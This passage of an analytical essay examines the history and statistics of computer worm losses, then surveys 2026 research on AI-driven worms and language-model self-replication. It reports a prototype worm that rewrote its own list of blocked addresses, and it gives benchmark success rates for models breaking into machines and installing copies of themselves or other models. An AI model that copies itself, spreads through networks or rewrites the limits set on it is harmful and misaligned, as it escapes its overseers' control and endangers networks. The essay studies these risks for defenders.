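If dependence raised the loss per machine and the spillover, something else must have held down total losses after 2004. The number of costly worms fell after that year. Before then, growing connectivity had increased infections. Peter Tippett of the security company ICSA.net told Congress that the leading viruses of the early 1990s took three years to spread and cost $50 million combined (McAlary 2000, *Love Bug Computer Virus*). ILOVEYOU became the world's most common virus in about four hours.

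One likely reason for the fall is that Microsoft changed its default settings. After ILOVEYOU it released an update for its email program, Outlook, that blocked the most dangerous kinds of attachment, and in August 2004 it turned on the Windows firewall for everyone who installed its latest update. Sasser, the last worm in the costly run, had come out that spring, so the timing fits. But SoBig and MyDoom spread widely by email years after the Outlook update, presumably because many people used older or different programs.

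According to Softpedia's *Microsoft Windows 10 immune to Petya, most victims running Windows 7*, Microsoft reported in 2017 that NotPetya could not compromise Windows 10 and that most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, which was then eight years old. Microsoft had an interest in selling Windows 10, though, and its data did not cover most of the machines at Merck and Maersk.

Faster patching probably helped too, but the evidence is weaker. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw that Slammer used six months before the outbreak. Many administrators had not installed it because it required many manual changes and earlier fixes had crashed their systems. Panko reports that Microsoft automated the installation after the attack. Automatic updates later meant that owners of home computers no longer had to decide whether to install fixes.

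Large companies remained slow to install updates. NotPetya relied partly on a flaw that Microsoft had already fixed, and Crosignani and colleagues write that many firms reportedly put off updates for fear of disrupting other software. The worm could spread from a single unpatched computer to patched ones. In Cyentia Institute's data, flaws with available fixes played a part in 22 of the 103 extreme losses, and those 22 cost $8 billion of the $18 billion total. Patching also can't protect against a flaw that has no fix yet, and this limit will matter more if AI-driven worms become able to find new flaws.

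Criminals also found better ways to make money than mass infection. A worm that spreads widely draws attention from security companies and police, and most of its victims can pay little. A criminal who breaks into one company can study it and demand a sum it can afford. Among the extreme losses that the Cyentia Institute studied, data thefts, ransomware, fraud and stolen cryptocurrency were by far the most common and costly. WannaCry, which spread indiscriminately, accounted for only $255 million of those losses.

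This explanation fits the decline in worms, but it implies that some of the harm moved elsewhere. Aldasoro and colleagues found that the average cost of a cyber incident rose throughout the 2010s, even as the number of incidents fell somewhat after 2016. The explanation also applies only to attackers who want money. The Cyentia Institute attributes 43 percent of the extreme losses it studied to attackers with links to governments. NotPetya, the work of Russian military intelligence, displayed a ransom demand, but its makers had kept no means of unlocking the files.

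Backups and separated networks limited the loss once a worm got in. A separated network is divided into sections so that a program in one cannot easily reach the others. Columbia University's School of International and Public Affairs (Columbia SIPA, 2022) uses Maersk as a teaching case for both measures. Maersk lost 20 times as much as WPP, whose systems were not fully connected. Separation explains only part of that difference, because Maersk was a bigger company and moved physical goods.

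Manual fallback is better supported, because it appears in almost every outbreak. Maersk moved most of its volume by hand, and during the Slammer outbreak a Boston hospital processed patients' orders on paper for about six hours. Paper worked because the staff still knew how to use it and the outages were short. TNT's case shows the limits of working by hand for longer. This protection probably weakens as companies drop their old procedures and lose the people who remember them, so it may be the one that growing dependence most directly undermines.

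People can undo most digital damage. Beiersdorf recorded €35 million of sales a quarter late instead of losing them, Maersk was running again after ten days, and most of the Morris worm's damage was temporary. But a company that cannot make its product for weeks may lose the sales for good, as Merck did, and its customers may not come back. Repair therefore reduces the loss per machine but doesn't eliminate it, and it protects companies much better if their orders can wait.

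### How much of it was luck

Those who expect worse reply that the worst worms could easily have done more, and Slammer is their best example. It began to spread at 05:30 universal time on a Saturday, when most American and European offices were closed, and Panko thinks it could have been much worse in the middle of their working day. It also contained no destructive code. SpaceDaily reported that Nicholas Weaver, one of the researchers who analyzed the worm, said a slightly larger program could have erased the hard drives of infected machines. Defenders could not have prevented that, because Slammer infected more than 90 percent of the vulnerable computers within ten minutes, long before anybody began to filter its traffic.

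NotPetya's creators may also have limited its reach deliberately. Security MEA reports Microsoft's view that the worm had less time to spread than it could have had, and that its limited reach appeared intentional. That would fit an attack on Ukraine that went further than its creators wanted, although any restraint did little to protect Maersk and Merck.

Maersk may also have been lucky. A reader commented on the blog Schneier on Security (2019) that the company's offsite backup would not have helped without a power outage, which had reportedly kept a crucial server offline when the worm struck. This is weak evidence, but the possibility matters because Maersk's ten-day recovery is the usual example of how quickly a large company can rebuild.

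Bad luck also played a part in NotPetya. The NSA tool that helped the worm spread had leaked in April 2017, only two months before the attack. Without that leak, NotPetya would probably have infected fewer machines.

Luck explains the severity of single outbreaks better than it explains the lull after 2004. Slammer came before 2004, so a more destructive version would have raised the early peak and made the later decline steeper. Luck could explain the lull only if, for two decades, hardly anybody able to release a very destructive worm wanted to. That is possible, since criminals had more profitable options and governments had reasons to avoid the consequences. If so, the low number of infections depended partly on the motives of a few attackers, which can change much faster than the defenses of millions of computers.

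## Whether worm losses are heavy-tailed, and what a past maximum shows

The two decades since MyDoom may be a poor guide to the worst worm still possible. How poor a guide they are depends on how worm losses are distributed. Human heights cluster around an average, so the tallest of a thousand people is nearly as tall as the tallest of a million. Earthquakes and private fortunes don't cluster this way, and a longer list of them usually contains a much larger one. If worm losses behave like earthquakes, a future loss could be much larger than any so far.

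### Power laws and lognormals

A power law is the simplest model of a heavy tail. Above some minimum size m, the chance that a loss exceeds x is

P(loss > x) = (m / x)^a

The number a is the tail exponent, and the tail is heavier when a is smaller. Suppose 1,000 outbreaks cost over $1 billion each. With a = 0.7, about 200 would cost over $10 billion, 40 over $100 billion and 8 over $1 trillion. With a = 1.3, about 50 would cost over $10 billion, two or three over $100 billion, and probably none over $1 trillion.

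The theoretical average loss is finite only if the exponent a is above 1. Losses can be sorted into tenfold bands, such as $1 billion to $10 billion and $10 billion to $100 billion. With a = 0.7, each band holds a fifth as many events as the band below it, but the events are ten times as large, so the band adds twice as much to the total. The contributions keep growing, so the average is infinite. With a = 1.3, each band adds only half as much as the band below, so the sum stays finite and the average is m × a / (a − 1), or about 4.3 times the minimum loss, m.

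Real losses are finite, because a worm cannot destroy more than exists. In practice, an exponent below 1 means that the average of past losses is a bad forecast. The average drifts upward as the record lengthens, because occasionally one event causes a larger loss than most of the earlier events combined.

Some papers report the exponent of the density, which describes the chance of a loss near x rather than above x. For a power law, the density exponent is a + 1, so a density exponent of 1.7 corresponds to a tail exponent of 0.7.

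The main rival to the power law is the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

P(loss > x) = 1 − Φ((ln x − μ) / σ)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. The median loss is e^μ and the average is e^(μ + σ²/2), which is always finite. A lognormal with a large σ can still have a very heavy tail, but each further tenfold rise in size cuts the frequency by a larger factor than the one before, whereas under a power law the factor is constant.

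The two are hard to tell apart in real data. In *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events*, Shevchenko, Jang and colleagues (2022) studied 4,667 losses from 2008 to 2020, collected by Advisen, a company that sells data to insurers. About 85 percent were below $2 million, yet the largest 0.5 percent added up to roughly as much as all the others. The researchers fitted a lognormal with a median of $108,000 and an average of $16.8 million, about 160 times the median. Their breakdown by category gives an average recorded loss nearer $11 million, so the $16.8 million evidently comes from the fitted curve.

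Their published figures imply a σ of about 3.2. The next table compares that lognormal with a power law with a tail exponent of 0.89, chosen so that the two curves agree at $100 million and $1 billion. It gives the expected number of losses above each size per million losses.

| Loss above | Lognormal | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 15,900 | 15,900 |
| $1 billion | 2,050 | 2,050 |
| $10 billion | 160 | 260 |
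| $100 billion | 8 | 34 |
| $1 trillion | 0.2 | 4.4 |

In the actual data, 1.4 percent of the losses exceeded $100 million and 0.17 percent exceeded $1 billion, which is close to both curves. But only eight of the 4,667 losses exceeded $1 billion, too few to show which curve is right for larger losses. At $100 billion, the power law makes a loss four times as likely as the lognormal does, and at $1 trillion about 19 times as likely. The power law also has an infinite average, unlike the lognormal, though both fit the data about equally well.

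### Estimates from thefts, company losses and police complaints

*Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) gave an early estimate of how heavy the tail of cyber losses is, using data theft. It analyzed 956 incidents between 2000 and 2008, mostly in the United States, in which organizations lost people's personal records, and measured size by the number of identities lost. Above about 70,000 identities, the incidents followed a power law with a tail exponent of 0.7 ± 0.1 over more than a thousandfold range of sizes. The exponent was the same before and after July 2006, when a steep rise in the number of incidents leveled off, and it was much the same for businesses, schools, governments and medical organizations.

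Eling, Ibragimov and Ning (2023), in *Time dynamics of cyber risk*, used three large databases of incidents at companies and public institutions, two of which record losses in money. They concluded that cyber losses have an infinite average in most cases. This is well supported for numbers of records, where their preferred estimates of the tail index run from 0.4 to 0.8, since an index below 1 implies an infinite average. It is less certain for monetary losses. The table gives their estimates for monetary losses alongside the others, with the 95 percent range in brackets. The database from SAS, a software company, covers only losses above $100,000.

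| Study | What it measured | Tail exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Maillart and Sornette | Identities lost per incident | 0.7 (± 0.1) |
| Eling and colleagues | Malicious incidents, Advisen | 0.90 (0.63–1.17) |
| Eling and colleagues | Negligent incidents, Advisen | 0.64 (0.33–0.94) |
| Eling and colleagues | Malicious incidents, SAS | 0.97 (0.64–1.29) |
| Eling and colleagues | Negligent incidents, SAS | 1.15 (0.66–1.64) |
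| Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022) | Complaints to French police | 1.24 (1.21–1.26) |

Three of the four monetary estimates from Eling and colleagues are below 1, but only one has a range that rules out a finite average. The ranges are wide because each estimate uses only the 34 to 87 largest losses in its group. The same researchers found that ordinary operational losses, such as fraud and processing errors, have exponents of 1.05 to 1.11 in the SAS data. So cyber losses may be less unusual than the phrase "infinite mean" suggests.

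The French estimate is the highest and seems the most precise. In *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, Dacorogna and colleagues studied complaints to the Gendarmerie, which polices rural areas and the outskirts of towns. Of these, 60,985 reported a financial loss, and the tail began at about €10,000. They concluded that the average loss is finite, which they consider necessary for insurance.

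They then checked their result with a standard method, the Hill estimator, and got a tail exponent of about 1.04, with a range of 0.73 to 1.82 once their figures are converted to the exponent used here. That range includes values on both sides of 1, but its width looks like an arithmetic slip. Some 2,100 complaints lay above the threshold, and with that many the paper's formula gives a range ten times narrower, from about 1.00 to 1.09. If the narrower range is right, the two methods disagree, and the average is barely rather than comfortably finite.

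The Cyentia Institute, whose review of extreme losses supplied some of the NotPetya figures, models cyber losses with a lognormal distribution, which always has a finite average. Shevchenko and colleagues also fitted a lognormal, but they consider their data consistent with other models in which the average may be infinite for some types of risk and company.

None of these studies samples worms. Nearly every entry in their data is one organization's loss or one person's complaint, while a worm's loss is the total across thousands of victims. In the data used by Shevchenko and colleagues, worms fall into a category for disrupted networks and websites, which also covers viruses, intrusions and floods of traffic. That category holds 181 of the 4,667 losses. Another category, meant for disruptions too widespread to assign to individual organizations, fits Slammer fairly well but holds one loss,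 of $390,000.

Total losses from worms should arguably be at least as heavy-tailed as the losses of single companies. If one company's loss can be enormous, so can the total for an outbreak that hits many companies. A few victims then make up much of the total, as Merck and FedEx did for NotPetya. The number of victims also varies, which spreads the totals further.

But the heavy tail in data theft has a cause that may not apply to worms. Maillart and Sornette found that the largest possible theft grows faster than the size of the organization, roughly as the number of employees to the power 1.3. They also inferred that a thief who gets into an organization is about as likely to take a great many records as a few. Since a small number of organizations are very large, thefts follow a power law. A worm can infect only the connected computers that have the weakness it exploits, so their number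 limits the size of an outbreak. Slammer had nearly reached its limit within ten minutes. Outbreak sizes might follow a power law up to such a limit, but not beyond it.

### The insurance claims of 2020 to 2024

The study closest to the question, *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, September 2026), examines whether cyber events with many victims follow a power law. Johansmeyer's list has only six events from the last decade, too few for a test, so Henderson and colleagues looked for smaller events of the same kind. These "cyber kittens" hit at least two organizations and cost less than $1 billion. Their central assumption is that kittens and catastrophes come from one distribution, in which case the many small events reveal the shape of the tail.

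The researchers used Gemini, Google's language model, to classify cyber insurance claims filed between 2020 and 2024. From the description in each claim, it labeled the loss as isolated or part of a wider event, and named the event. After merging duplicate names and dropping events with a single victim, the researchers had more than 150 events and over 5,000 claims. They checked by hand 300 claims that Gemini had assigned to a wider event and found four errors. They found none in 300 claims it had labeled isolated.

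The researchers measured each event by the number of insured organizations that had claimed for it, giving more weight to years with fewer claims. They did not use the value of the claims because a policy pays nothing below its deductible or above its limit, and many of the claims were still open. They argue that the number of claimants can stand in for economic loss because all four events on Johansmeyer's list from those years rank among their ten largest.

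The ranking within the ten matches Johansmeyer's loss estimates less well. MOVEit comes first, although he puts its loss at only $1 billion, and CrowdStrike, the costliest of the four at $1.7 billion, comes third. CDK comes seventh, behind three events that are not on his list. The researchers acknowledge that events with equal numbers of victims can differ tenfold in cost. The gap can be wider for worms, since a machine that NotPetya wiped cost its owner far more than one that CrowdStrike's update crashed.

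The best-fitting power law has a density exponent of 1.74 and therefore a tail exponent of 0.74, so events ten times as large are about 5.5 times as rare. The paper's fifth equation misprints this factor as 10^−1.74, which would make them 55 times as rare, but its result, 0.183, is correct and matches 10^−0.74.

To test the fit, the researchers generated many artificial datasets from the fitted power law and fitted a new power law to each. In 52.4 percent of cases, the artificial data fit their power law worse than the real data fit theirs (p = 0.524). A p-value below 0.1 would conventionally have counted against the power law. But a high value shows only that the data are compatible with a power law, and the test can easily miss a departure from one when the sample has about 150 events and only the largest enter the fit.

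They also compared the power law with a lognormal and with a power law that has a cutoff, so that its tail eventually falls faster. They repeated the comparison on 10,000 samples redrawn from their own events. On average both alternatives fitted slightly better, but the difference was far from significant. They kept the pure power law because they were looking for a worst case. That is a reasonable choice for insurers, but it does not show that the tail follows a power law indefinitely.

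They used the 10,000 fits to calculate return periods, the average number of years between events of at least a given size. Sizes are multiples of MOVEit, the largest event in their data. The table rounds their results to whole years. For comparison, the last column gives a simpler calculation that starts from their 4.2 years for a MOVEit-sized event and applies the single best exponent of 0.74.

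| Size relative to MOVEit | Average return period (years) | Standard deviation (years) | Return period from the single best exponent (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 times | 28 | 40 | 23 |
| 100 times | 206 | 621 | 127 |
| 250 times | 474 | 1,904 | 250 |
| 1,000 times | 906 | 4,486 | 697 |

For the tenfold event and larger ones, the spread is wider than the value itself. The spread is lopsided because a minority of the samples produce very light tails and return periods of thousands of years. These long periods pull the averages above the periods in the last column.

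The thousandfold figure also looks wrong. The average return period across many power laws must grow by at least as large a factor with each tenfold increase in size as with the one before. Going from a tenfold to a hundredfold event multiplies the return period by 7.4, so a thousandfold event should come no more often than about once every 1,500 years. Perhaps the calculation dropped some of the samples with the lightest tails.

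The researchers concede that 28 years for a tenfold event seems too long. If MOVEit cost $1 billion, they count nine events of ten times that size in the 28 years since 1998, and Johansmeyer's final table lists ten. They reply that most of these came before 2005, and that only one event since then, the Storm Worm, was ten times as large as CrowdStrike's $1.7 billion loss. This defense is fair if the world changed around 2005, but it also means that the model describes the quiet period its data came from and would have badly underpredicted such events in earlier years.

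To estimate losses in dollars, the paper rounds MOVEit up to $2 billion, so an event with a hundred times as many victims would cost $200 billion and come about once in 206 years. This assumes that losses grow in proportion to the number of victims. The paper cites evidence against this from data breaches, where the loss per record falls as the breach grows.

The researchers also consider the pure power law too pessimistic because people react. As news of NotPetya spread, companies it had not yet reached switched off their computers. The researchers compare this with COVID-19, where many forecasts failed because they ignored how people change their behavior as deaths rise. The argument is sound for outbreaks that take hours or days, but much weaker for one as fast as Slammer.

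None of the four largest known events in the claims was a worm, so the exponent of 0.74 mostly reflects failures and break-ins at shared suppliers. The paper also includes thanks to Johansmeyer for guidance that substantially refined its story, so the paper is only partly an independent check on his view that cyber losses are manageable.

### An estimate from Johansmeyer's list

Johansmeyer's 24 events are few, but they include the worms. The Hill estimator gives a rough tail exponent for them. Choose a threshold u, take the k losses above it, and calculate

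a = k / [ln(x₁/u) + ln(x₂/u) + … + ln(xₖ/u)]

If many losses lie far above the threshold, the logarithms are large and the exponent is small. The table shows the formula's results for his losses in 2025 dollars at three thresholds. The last column gives an approximate 95 percent range, which accounts for the small number of events but not for errors in the loss figures.

| Threshold | Losses above it | Sum of logarithms | Tail exponent | Range |
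|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.8 billion, his cutoff | 24 | 48.4 | 0.50 | 0.30–0.69 |
| $5.2 billion, the 11th largest loss | 10 | 16.3 | 0.61 | 0.23–1.00 |
| $13 billion, the 10th largest loss | 9 | 7.1 | 1.27 | 0.44–2.09 |

The whole list gives an exponent of 0.5, which would mean an infinite average. The ten largest losses, with the smallest of them as the threshold, give about 1.3, which would mean a finite average. Lowering the threshold to the next loss on the list halves this estimate, because no loss lies between $5.2 billion and $13 billion. With so little data, whether the average comes out finite depends on that one gap.

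The estimates for the ten largest losses concern worms, since worms caused all ten. They also depend on mi2g's figures. With Computer Economics' figures for Klez, SoBig and MyDoom instead, the estimate is 0.61 for the whole list and 0.96 for the ten largest losses, almost exactly on the dividing line.

The estimate of 0.5 is probably too low. Johansmeyer notes that smaller events attract less attention and leave fewer published figures, so his list probably omits more small events than large ones. Such omissions make a tail look heavier than it is. Maillart and Sornette saw the same effect in data theft, where reports of small incidents were plainly incomplete.

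But missing events cannot explain the whole difference. Ten losses on the list are $13 billion or more. If a single power law with an exponent of 1 held down to $0.8 billion, we would expect about 160 events above that level since 1998. Johansmeyer may have overlooked a few events, but is very unlikely to have overlooked 136. The tail therefore seems to steepen toward the top, as it would under a lognormal or a power law with a ceiling, unless the large figures are too crude to show its real shape.

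Worm losses are heavy-tailed in the looser sense under any of these models. The five largest events on Johansmeyer's list account for two-thirds of its total losses. We cannot tell from 24 uncertain figures whether the tail stays heavy beyond the largest loss so far.

### How the largest event grows with the number of events

Under a power law, the largest event in a record tends to grow as the record lengthens, even if nothing about the world changes. The typical largest of n events is about m × n^(1/a), where m is the smallest event size the power law covers and a is its exponent. Doubling the number of events multiplies the typical maximum by 4 if the exponent is 0.5, by 2.6 if it is 0.74 and by 1.7 if it is 1.27. A lognormal maximum also grows, but by a smaller factor with each doubling.

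The total grows in a similar way when the exponent is below 1. Maillart and Sornette calculated that the total number of identities lost would rise as time to the power 1.4, even if the yearly number of incidents stayed the same. Doubling the time would then multiply the losses by about 2.6. They concluded that this mechanism alone would make the internet seem ever more dangerous.

This applies to single companies too. Eling and colleagues corrected their data for late reporting, since an incident took more than two years on average to enter the Advisen database after first notice. After the correction, the number of malicious incidents had grown exponentially for two decades, while the distribution of their sizes had not changed significantly. Because more incidents of unchanged severity still produce larger records, a rising record of company losses is poor evidence that individual attacks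 have become more damaging.

A larger number of worms probably does not by itself explain why peak damage rose between the Morris worm and ILOVEYOU. Only three worms up to 2000 have loss estimates in the table of outbreaks, and going from one event to three typically raises the maximum about fourfold at an exponent of 0.74, or ninefold at 0.5. The central estimates rose about a thousandfold after inflation. Counting 1990s outbreaks without loss estimates would narrow the gap, but a thousandfold rise would take 166 times as many events at an exponent of 0.74. The largest possible loss must also have risen, as one would expect when the network gained hundreds of millions of users, because a network of 60,000 computers could not have produced a loss in the billions.

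### Chance in the order of the events

No worm after 2004 broke the record, which is what one should expect even if worms had not become any less costly. If the losses from 17 worms come in random order, with no trend over time, each worm is equally likely to be the most costly, whatever the distribution of losses. Thirteen of the 17 worms on Johansmeyer's list came before 2005, so the chance that the most costly would be among them is 13 in 17, or 76 percent.

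By the same reasoning, the next worm large enough for the list would have a 1 in 18 chance of breaking the record. The tail exponent determines how large a new record is likely to be. If the exponent is 0.74, a record-breaking loss has an even chance of being at least 2.6 times the old record. If it is 1.27, the factor is 1.7.

Johansmeyer's evidence for a decline does not rest on the record alone. On his figures the five largest events, SoBig, MyDoom, Klez, ILOVEYOU and Yaha, all happened between 2000 and 2004. Fourteen of his 24 events date from 2004 or earlier. If the order were random, the chance that all five of the largest would fall among the first 14 is the number of ways to choose 5 events from 14, divided by the number of ways to choose 5 from 24:

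2,002 / 42,504 = 4.7 percent

That is suggestive, but it compares different kinds of event. Six of the ten later events were not worms, and all six were small. With worms alone, the question is how often the five largest of 17 would fall among the first 13:

1,287 / 6,188 = 20.8 percent

About 20 percent of random orderings would therefore look like a decline in the size of worm losses. The choice of the five largest losses is arbitrary, and a different number changes the result. The seven largest losses also all came before 2005, if Mimail, which ties with Storm Worm, is ranked above it. The chance of that in a random ordering is 1 percent for all events and 9 percent for worms.

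The later worms Storm Worm, Conficker, NotPetya and WannaCry rank between seventh and eleventh of the 17 by loss, close to the middle. The early worms include all the largest losses but also the smallest, such as Slammer and Sasser. Both calculations also assume the loss figures are accurate. Without the six worms whose figures follow mi2g, three of the four largest losses came after 2004, and the apparent decline in size disappears.

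The evidence for a fall in frequency is much stronger. If worms had been equally likely in every year from 1999 through 2024, the chance that 13 or more of the 17 would come in the first six years would be about 1 in 200,000. Leaving out Yaha, Swen and Mimail, whose place on the list is doubtful, raises the chance to about 1 in 6,000. Both figures are somewhat too low, because the period was chosen with the result already known and because the outbreaks were not independent, several having spread through the same email programs. But no reasonable correction would bring the chance near one in five.

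Fewer worms would also lower the peak, even if each one tended to be just as costly. The largest of four losses is typically (4/13)^(1/a) times the largest of thirteen. This is about a tenth when the exponent a is 0.5, a fifth when it is 0.74 and two-fifths when it is 1.27. On Johansmeyer's figures, the largest loss after 2004 was Storm Worm's $17.5 billion, about a quarter of SoBig's $73 billion. So even if one accepts mi2g's numbers, the drop in the peak is about what the drop in the number of worms would produce by itself.

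## What AI-driven worms have done so far

Costly worms became rarer after 2004, partly because software makers fixed known flaws faster and shipped safer default settings. Those measures work well against a worm whose author decided in advance how it would spread, but they may work less well against an AI-driven worm, which uses a language model to choose how to spread to each new machine. Researchers have built such worms and watched them spread on closed test networks. Criminals have used AI to break into real organizations, but no outbreak of an AI-driven worm has been confirmed.

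### What a language model adds

A conventional worm, even one with several methods of attack like Nimda, can use only those that someone wrote into it beforehand. A worm that uses a language model can inspect each machine and look for that machine's weaknesses, such as an out-of-date program on one computer and a factory-set password on the next. It can also use a flaw that became public after the worm's release.

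A worm that can use many flaws can infect more computers than a worm that relies on one, and it is harder to stop. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 percent of computers have a certain flaw. A worm that relies on it can infect at most 5 percent of computers, and fixing the flaw everywhere stops the worm. Now suppose a worm can use any of ten flaws, each found independently on a random 5 percent of computers. About 40 percent of computers have at least one of them, and fixing one flaw everywhere lowers that only to 37 percent.

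A language model therefore mainly raises the number of machines a worm can infect. It does not by itself raise the loss per machine or the spillover. The worm still needs a weakness to exploit, so a well-maintained computer is still hard to infect.

### The Toronto prototype

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes the most complete AI-driven worm so far. The team, based mainly at the University of Toronto, released it on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and small connected devices, each with at least one known weakness. The worm ran on an open-weight model that anyone can download and run on a single high-end graphics chip. The researchers have not named the worm, and they withheld details that would help someone rebuild it.

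The worm could install its own copy of the model on an infected machine with a suitable chip. Copies of the worm on weaker machines sent their prompts to the stronger ones. The attacker therefore paid nothing for computing, and no AI company could cut off the worm's access to the model.

The researchers ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, without human help. The table gives the averages.

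| Step | Machines per run | Share of all 33 | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm identified the weakness | 31.3 | 95% | – |
| Worm gained full control | 23.1 | 70% | 73.8% |
| Worm installed a working copy | 20.4 | 61.8% | 88% |

The preprint's introduction mistakenly gives 73.8 percent as the share of the network that the worm exploited. The correct share is 70 percent. The worm went on to control 73.8 percent of the machines with an identified weakness (23.1 divided by 31.3). The 61.8 percent for working copies is correct.

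Individual attempts to gain control of a machine succeeded 44 percent of the time. In two-thirds of the failures, the model had picked a suitable approach but written faulty code. The worm did better over a week because different copies kept trying the same machines. Still, it failed to take over about ten machines in an average run. If every attempt had the same 44 percent chance, a week of retries would have succeeded on nearly all of them, so some weaknesses were evidently much harder than others for this model to exploit.

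The worm also exploited three flaws made public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. Given published information about them, it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. This is the most worrying result for defenders, because a worm that can use newly published flaws gives them less time to install fixes. Many companies were already too slow to install them before WannaCry and NotPetya.

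The test network was much easier to attack than a real one. Every machine had a weakness, and none ran antivirus or other defensive software. In a real company, the worm would have had to find the vulnerable machines among many secure ones while security staff watched for it. Guan and colleagues acknowledge this and present the results as evidence of what the model can work out, rather than of how far a worm would spread through a defended network.

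The worm was also slow, adding about one machine every eight hours. It might have spread even more slowly without the researchers' hardware, because in the main runs it sent its questions to a shared pool of chips that they supplied. In a separate test, the worm set up its own model on a captured machine in 22 of 32 attempts.

That dependence on chips gives defenders an opening. If they disconnected every machine that runs the model and blocked the worm's access to any such machines outside the network, the remaining copies would have no model to reason with. Guan and colleagues write that disabling any subset of infected machines would not neutralize the worm, since the others would carry on, but this cannot hold for the machines that run the model.

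According to Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks*, the worm found a list of blocked addresses in its own code and rewrote it without being told to. The researchers had expected this kind of trouble and enforced their containment from outside the virtual machines. An AI-driven worm may therefore not stay within the limits its author sets.

*Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026) quotes David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who did not work on the study, calling it a "wake-up call". Lie added that AI can also help find and fix the weaknesses such a worm would use. The researchers recommend that companies test their own systems with AI tools and divide their networks into sections. The preprint had not been peer reviewed when it appeared in June 2026.

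### Tests of whether a model can copy itself

A worm that carries its own language model must copy many gigabytes to another computer and get the model running there, which is harder than copying a small file. Researchers call this self-replication and have tested it separately from worms.

In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that cover obtaining computing power, obtaining a model's files, installing them elsewhere and keeping the copy running. Its developers, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, found that the leading models of the time posed no credible threat of self-replication but could do many of the steps involved and were improving quickly. The models did well at tasks such as renting computing power and worse at installing copies and keeping access to them. AISI also cautioned that a model able to do each step might still fail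 to replicate itself from start to finish.

The next year, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, tested the whole. A model had to break into a vulnerable computer and start a working copy of a model there. Their results for Anthropic's Claude Opus, OpenAI's GPT and Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models were:

| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
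| Claude Opus 4 | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5 (122 billion parameters) | 6–19% |
| Qwen3.6 (27 billion parameters) | 33% |

One expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said the pace was new, with Anthropic's models going from 6 to 81 percent within twelve months. The Qwen result may matter more for worms, because the smaller Qwen model did as well as GPT-5.4 even though it runs on a single chip and anyone can download it.

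The 81 percent overstates how well the copies would spread, because Opus 4.6 was installing copies of Qwen rather than of itself. Qwen would have to make the next break-in, and it succeeded at most a third of the time. An outbreak grows only if each copy produces more than one further copy on average. Even at a success rate of one in three, a copy would have to make more than three attempts on average before someone removed it. That is plausible on a neglected network and much less so on a monitored one.

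### Anthropic's experiments with cheap devices

On 12 October 2026 Anthropic warned that small models may be only months away from copying themselves across smart ovens, television boxes and similar devices. A month earlier its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that AI might soon take over "the entire internet" with a lasting botnet, a network of infected machines under an attacker's control. According to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026), his warning raised eyebrows among security specialists. Anthropic's October research was a first attempt to explain how such a takeover might happen.

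Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, report that a model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on eight of nine kinds of hardware. An AI-driven worm would need this skill when it reached an unfamiliar device. But the nine kinds included powerful servers and a high-end gaming computer, which are far better suited to running a language model than a household appliance such as an oven.

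They also linked 15 television boxes, which cost about $55 each, and ran one larger model across all of them. It produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At that speed, a 750-word answer takes about 43 minutes. A worm running on these boxes would be extremely slow at working out a break-in, which can require many such answers.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes a test of actual spread across eight imitation Android devices in Google's cloud, each with a way in left open. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence by itself.

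Zhou and Freeman call this end-to-end replication, but GLM-5.2 never copied itself. With 744 billion parameters, it was far too big for the devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device. The models small enough to fit on the devices could not reliably do the whole job.

Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, with small self-copying models possible soon after. Chris Canal, who runs the AI evaluation company EquiStamp, said in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that he would have guessed the summer of 2027, though he thought Anthropic might know more than he did. The larger uncertainty is whether matching GLM-5.2 on a test with vulnerable devices would be enough to break into secured ones.

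Even if it were, Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to double only every few days. If it doubled every three days, going from one device to 500,000 would take 57 days, so defenders would have weeks to respond, compared with minutes for Slammer. But the network of infected devices would have no central computer to shut down, and people rarely check whether their television box is infected.

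TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* reports Anthropic's point that copying a model also produces conspicuous traffic, because the worm must send several gigabytes to each new device. The worm can spread more slowly to hide the traffic, but defenders gain an advantage either way.

### How new the threat is

The most detailed criticism comes from Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied worms since the early 2000s. He expects self-replicating models to appear but told Engadget that their form and consequences are a "completely open question".

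His first complaint is that the break-in was trivial. Anthropic concedes this. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026), an otherwise hostile article, quotes the company calling its test an "upper bound on real-world success". The objection applies less to the Toronto prototype, which had to find a variety of weaknesses itself, although the researchers had planted them.

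Bailey also argues that adaptable malware is old. He co-wrote a study of Mirai, a botnet made of home routers, cameras and other everyday devices. In 2016 its operators attacked Dyn, a company that helps direct internet traffic, making Amazon, PayPal, Twitter and other sites unreachable for many people in the United States and Europe. Mirai already ran on devices with different kinds of chip, but people had to do some work for each new kind. Bailey accepts that AI doing that work would be new, but he doesn't think Anthropic demonstrated it convincingly. Success on eight of nine kinds of hardware is some evidence that AI can get a model to run on different machines, but not that it can break into them.

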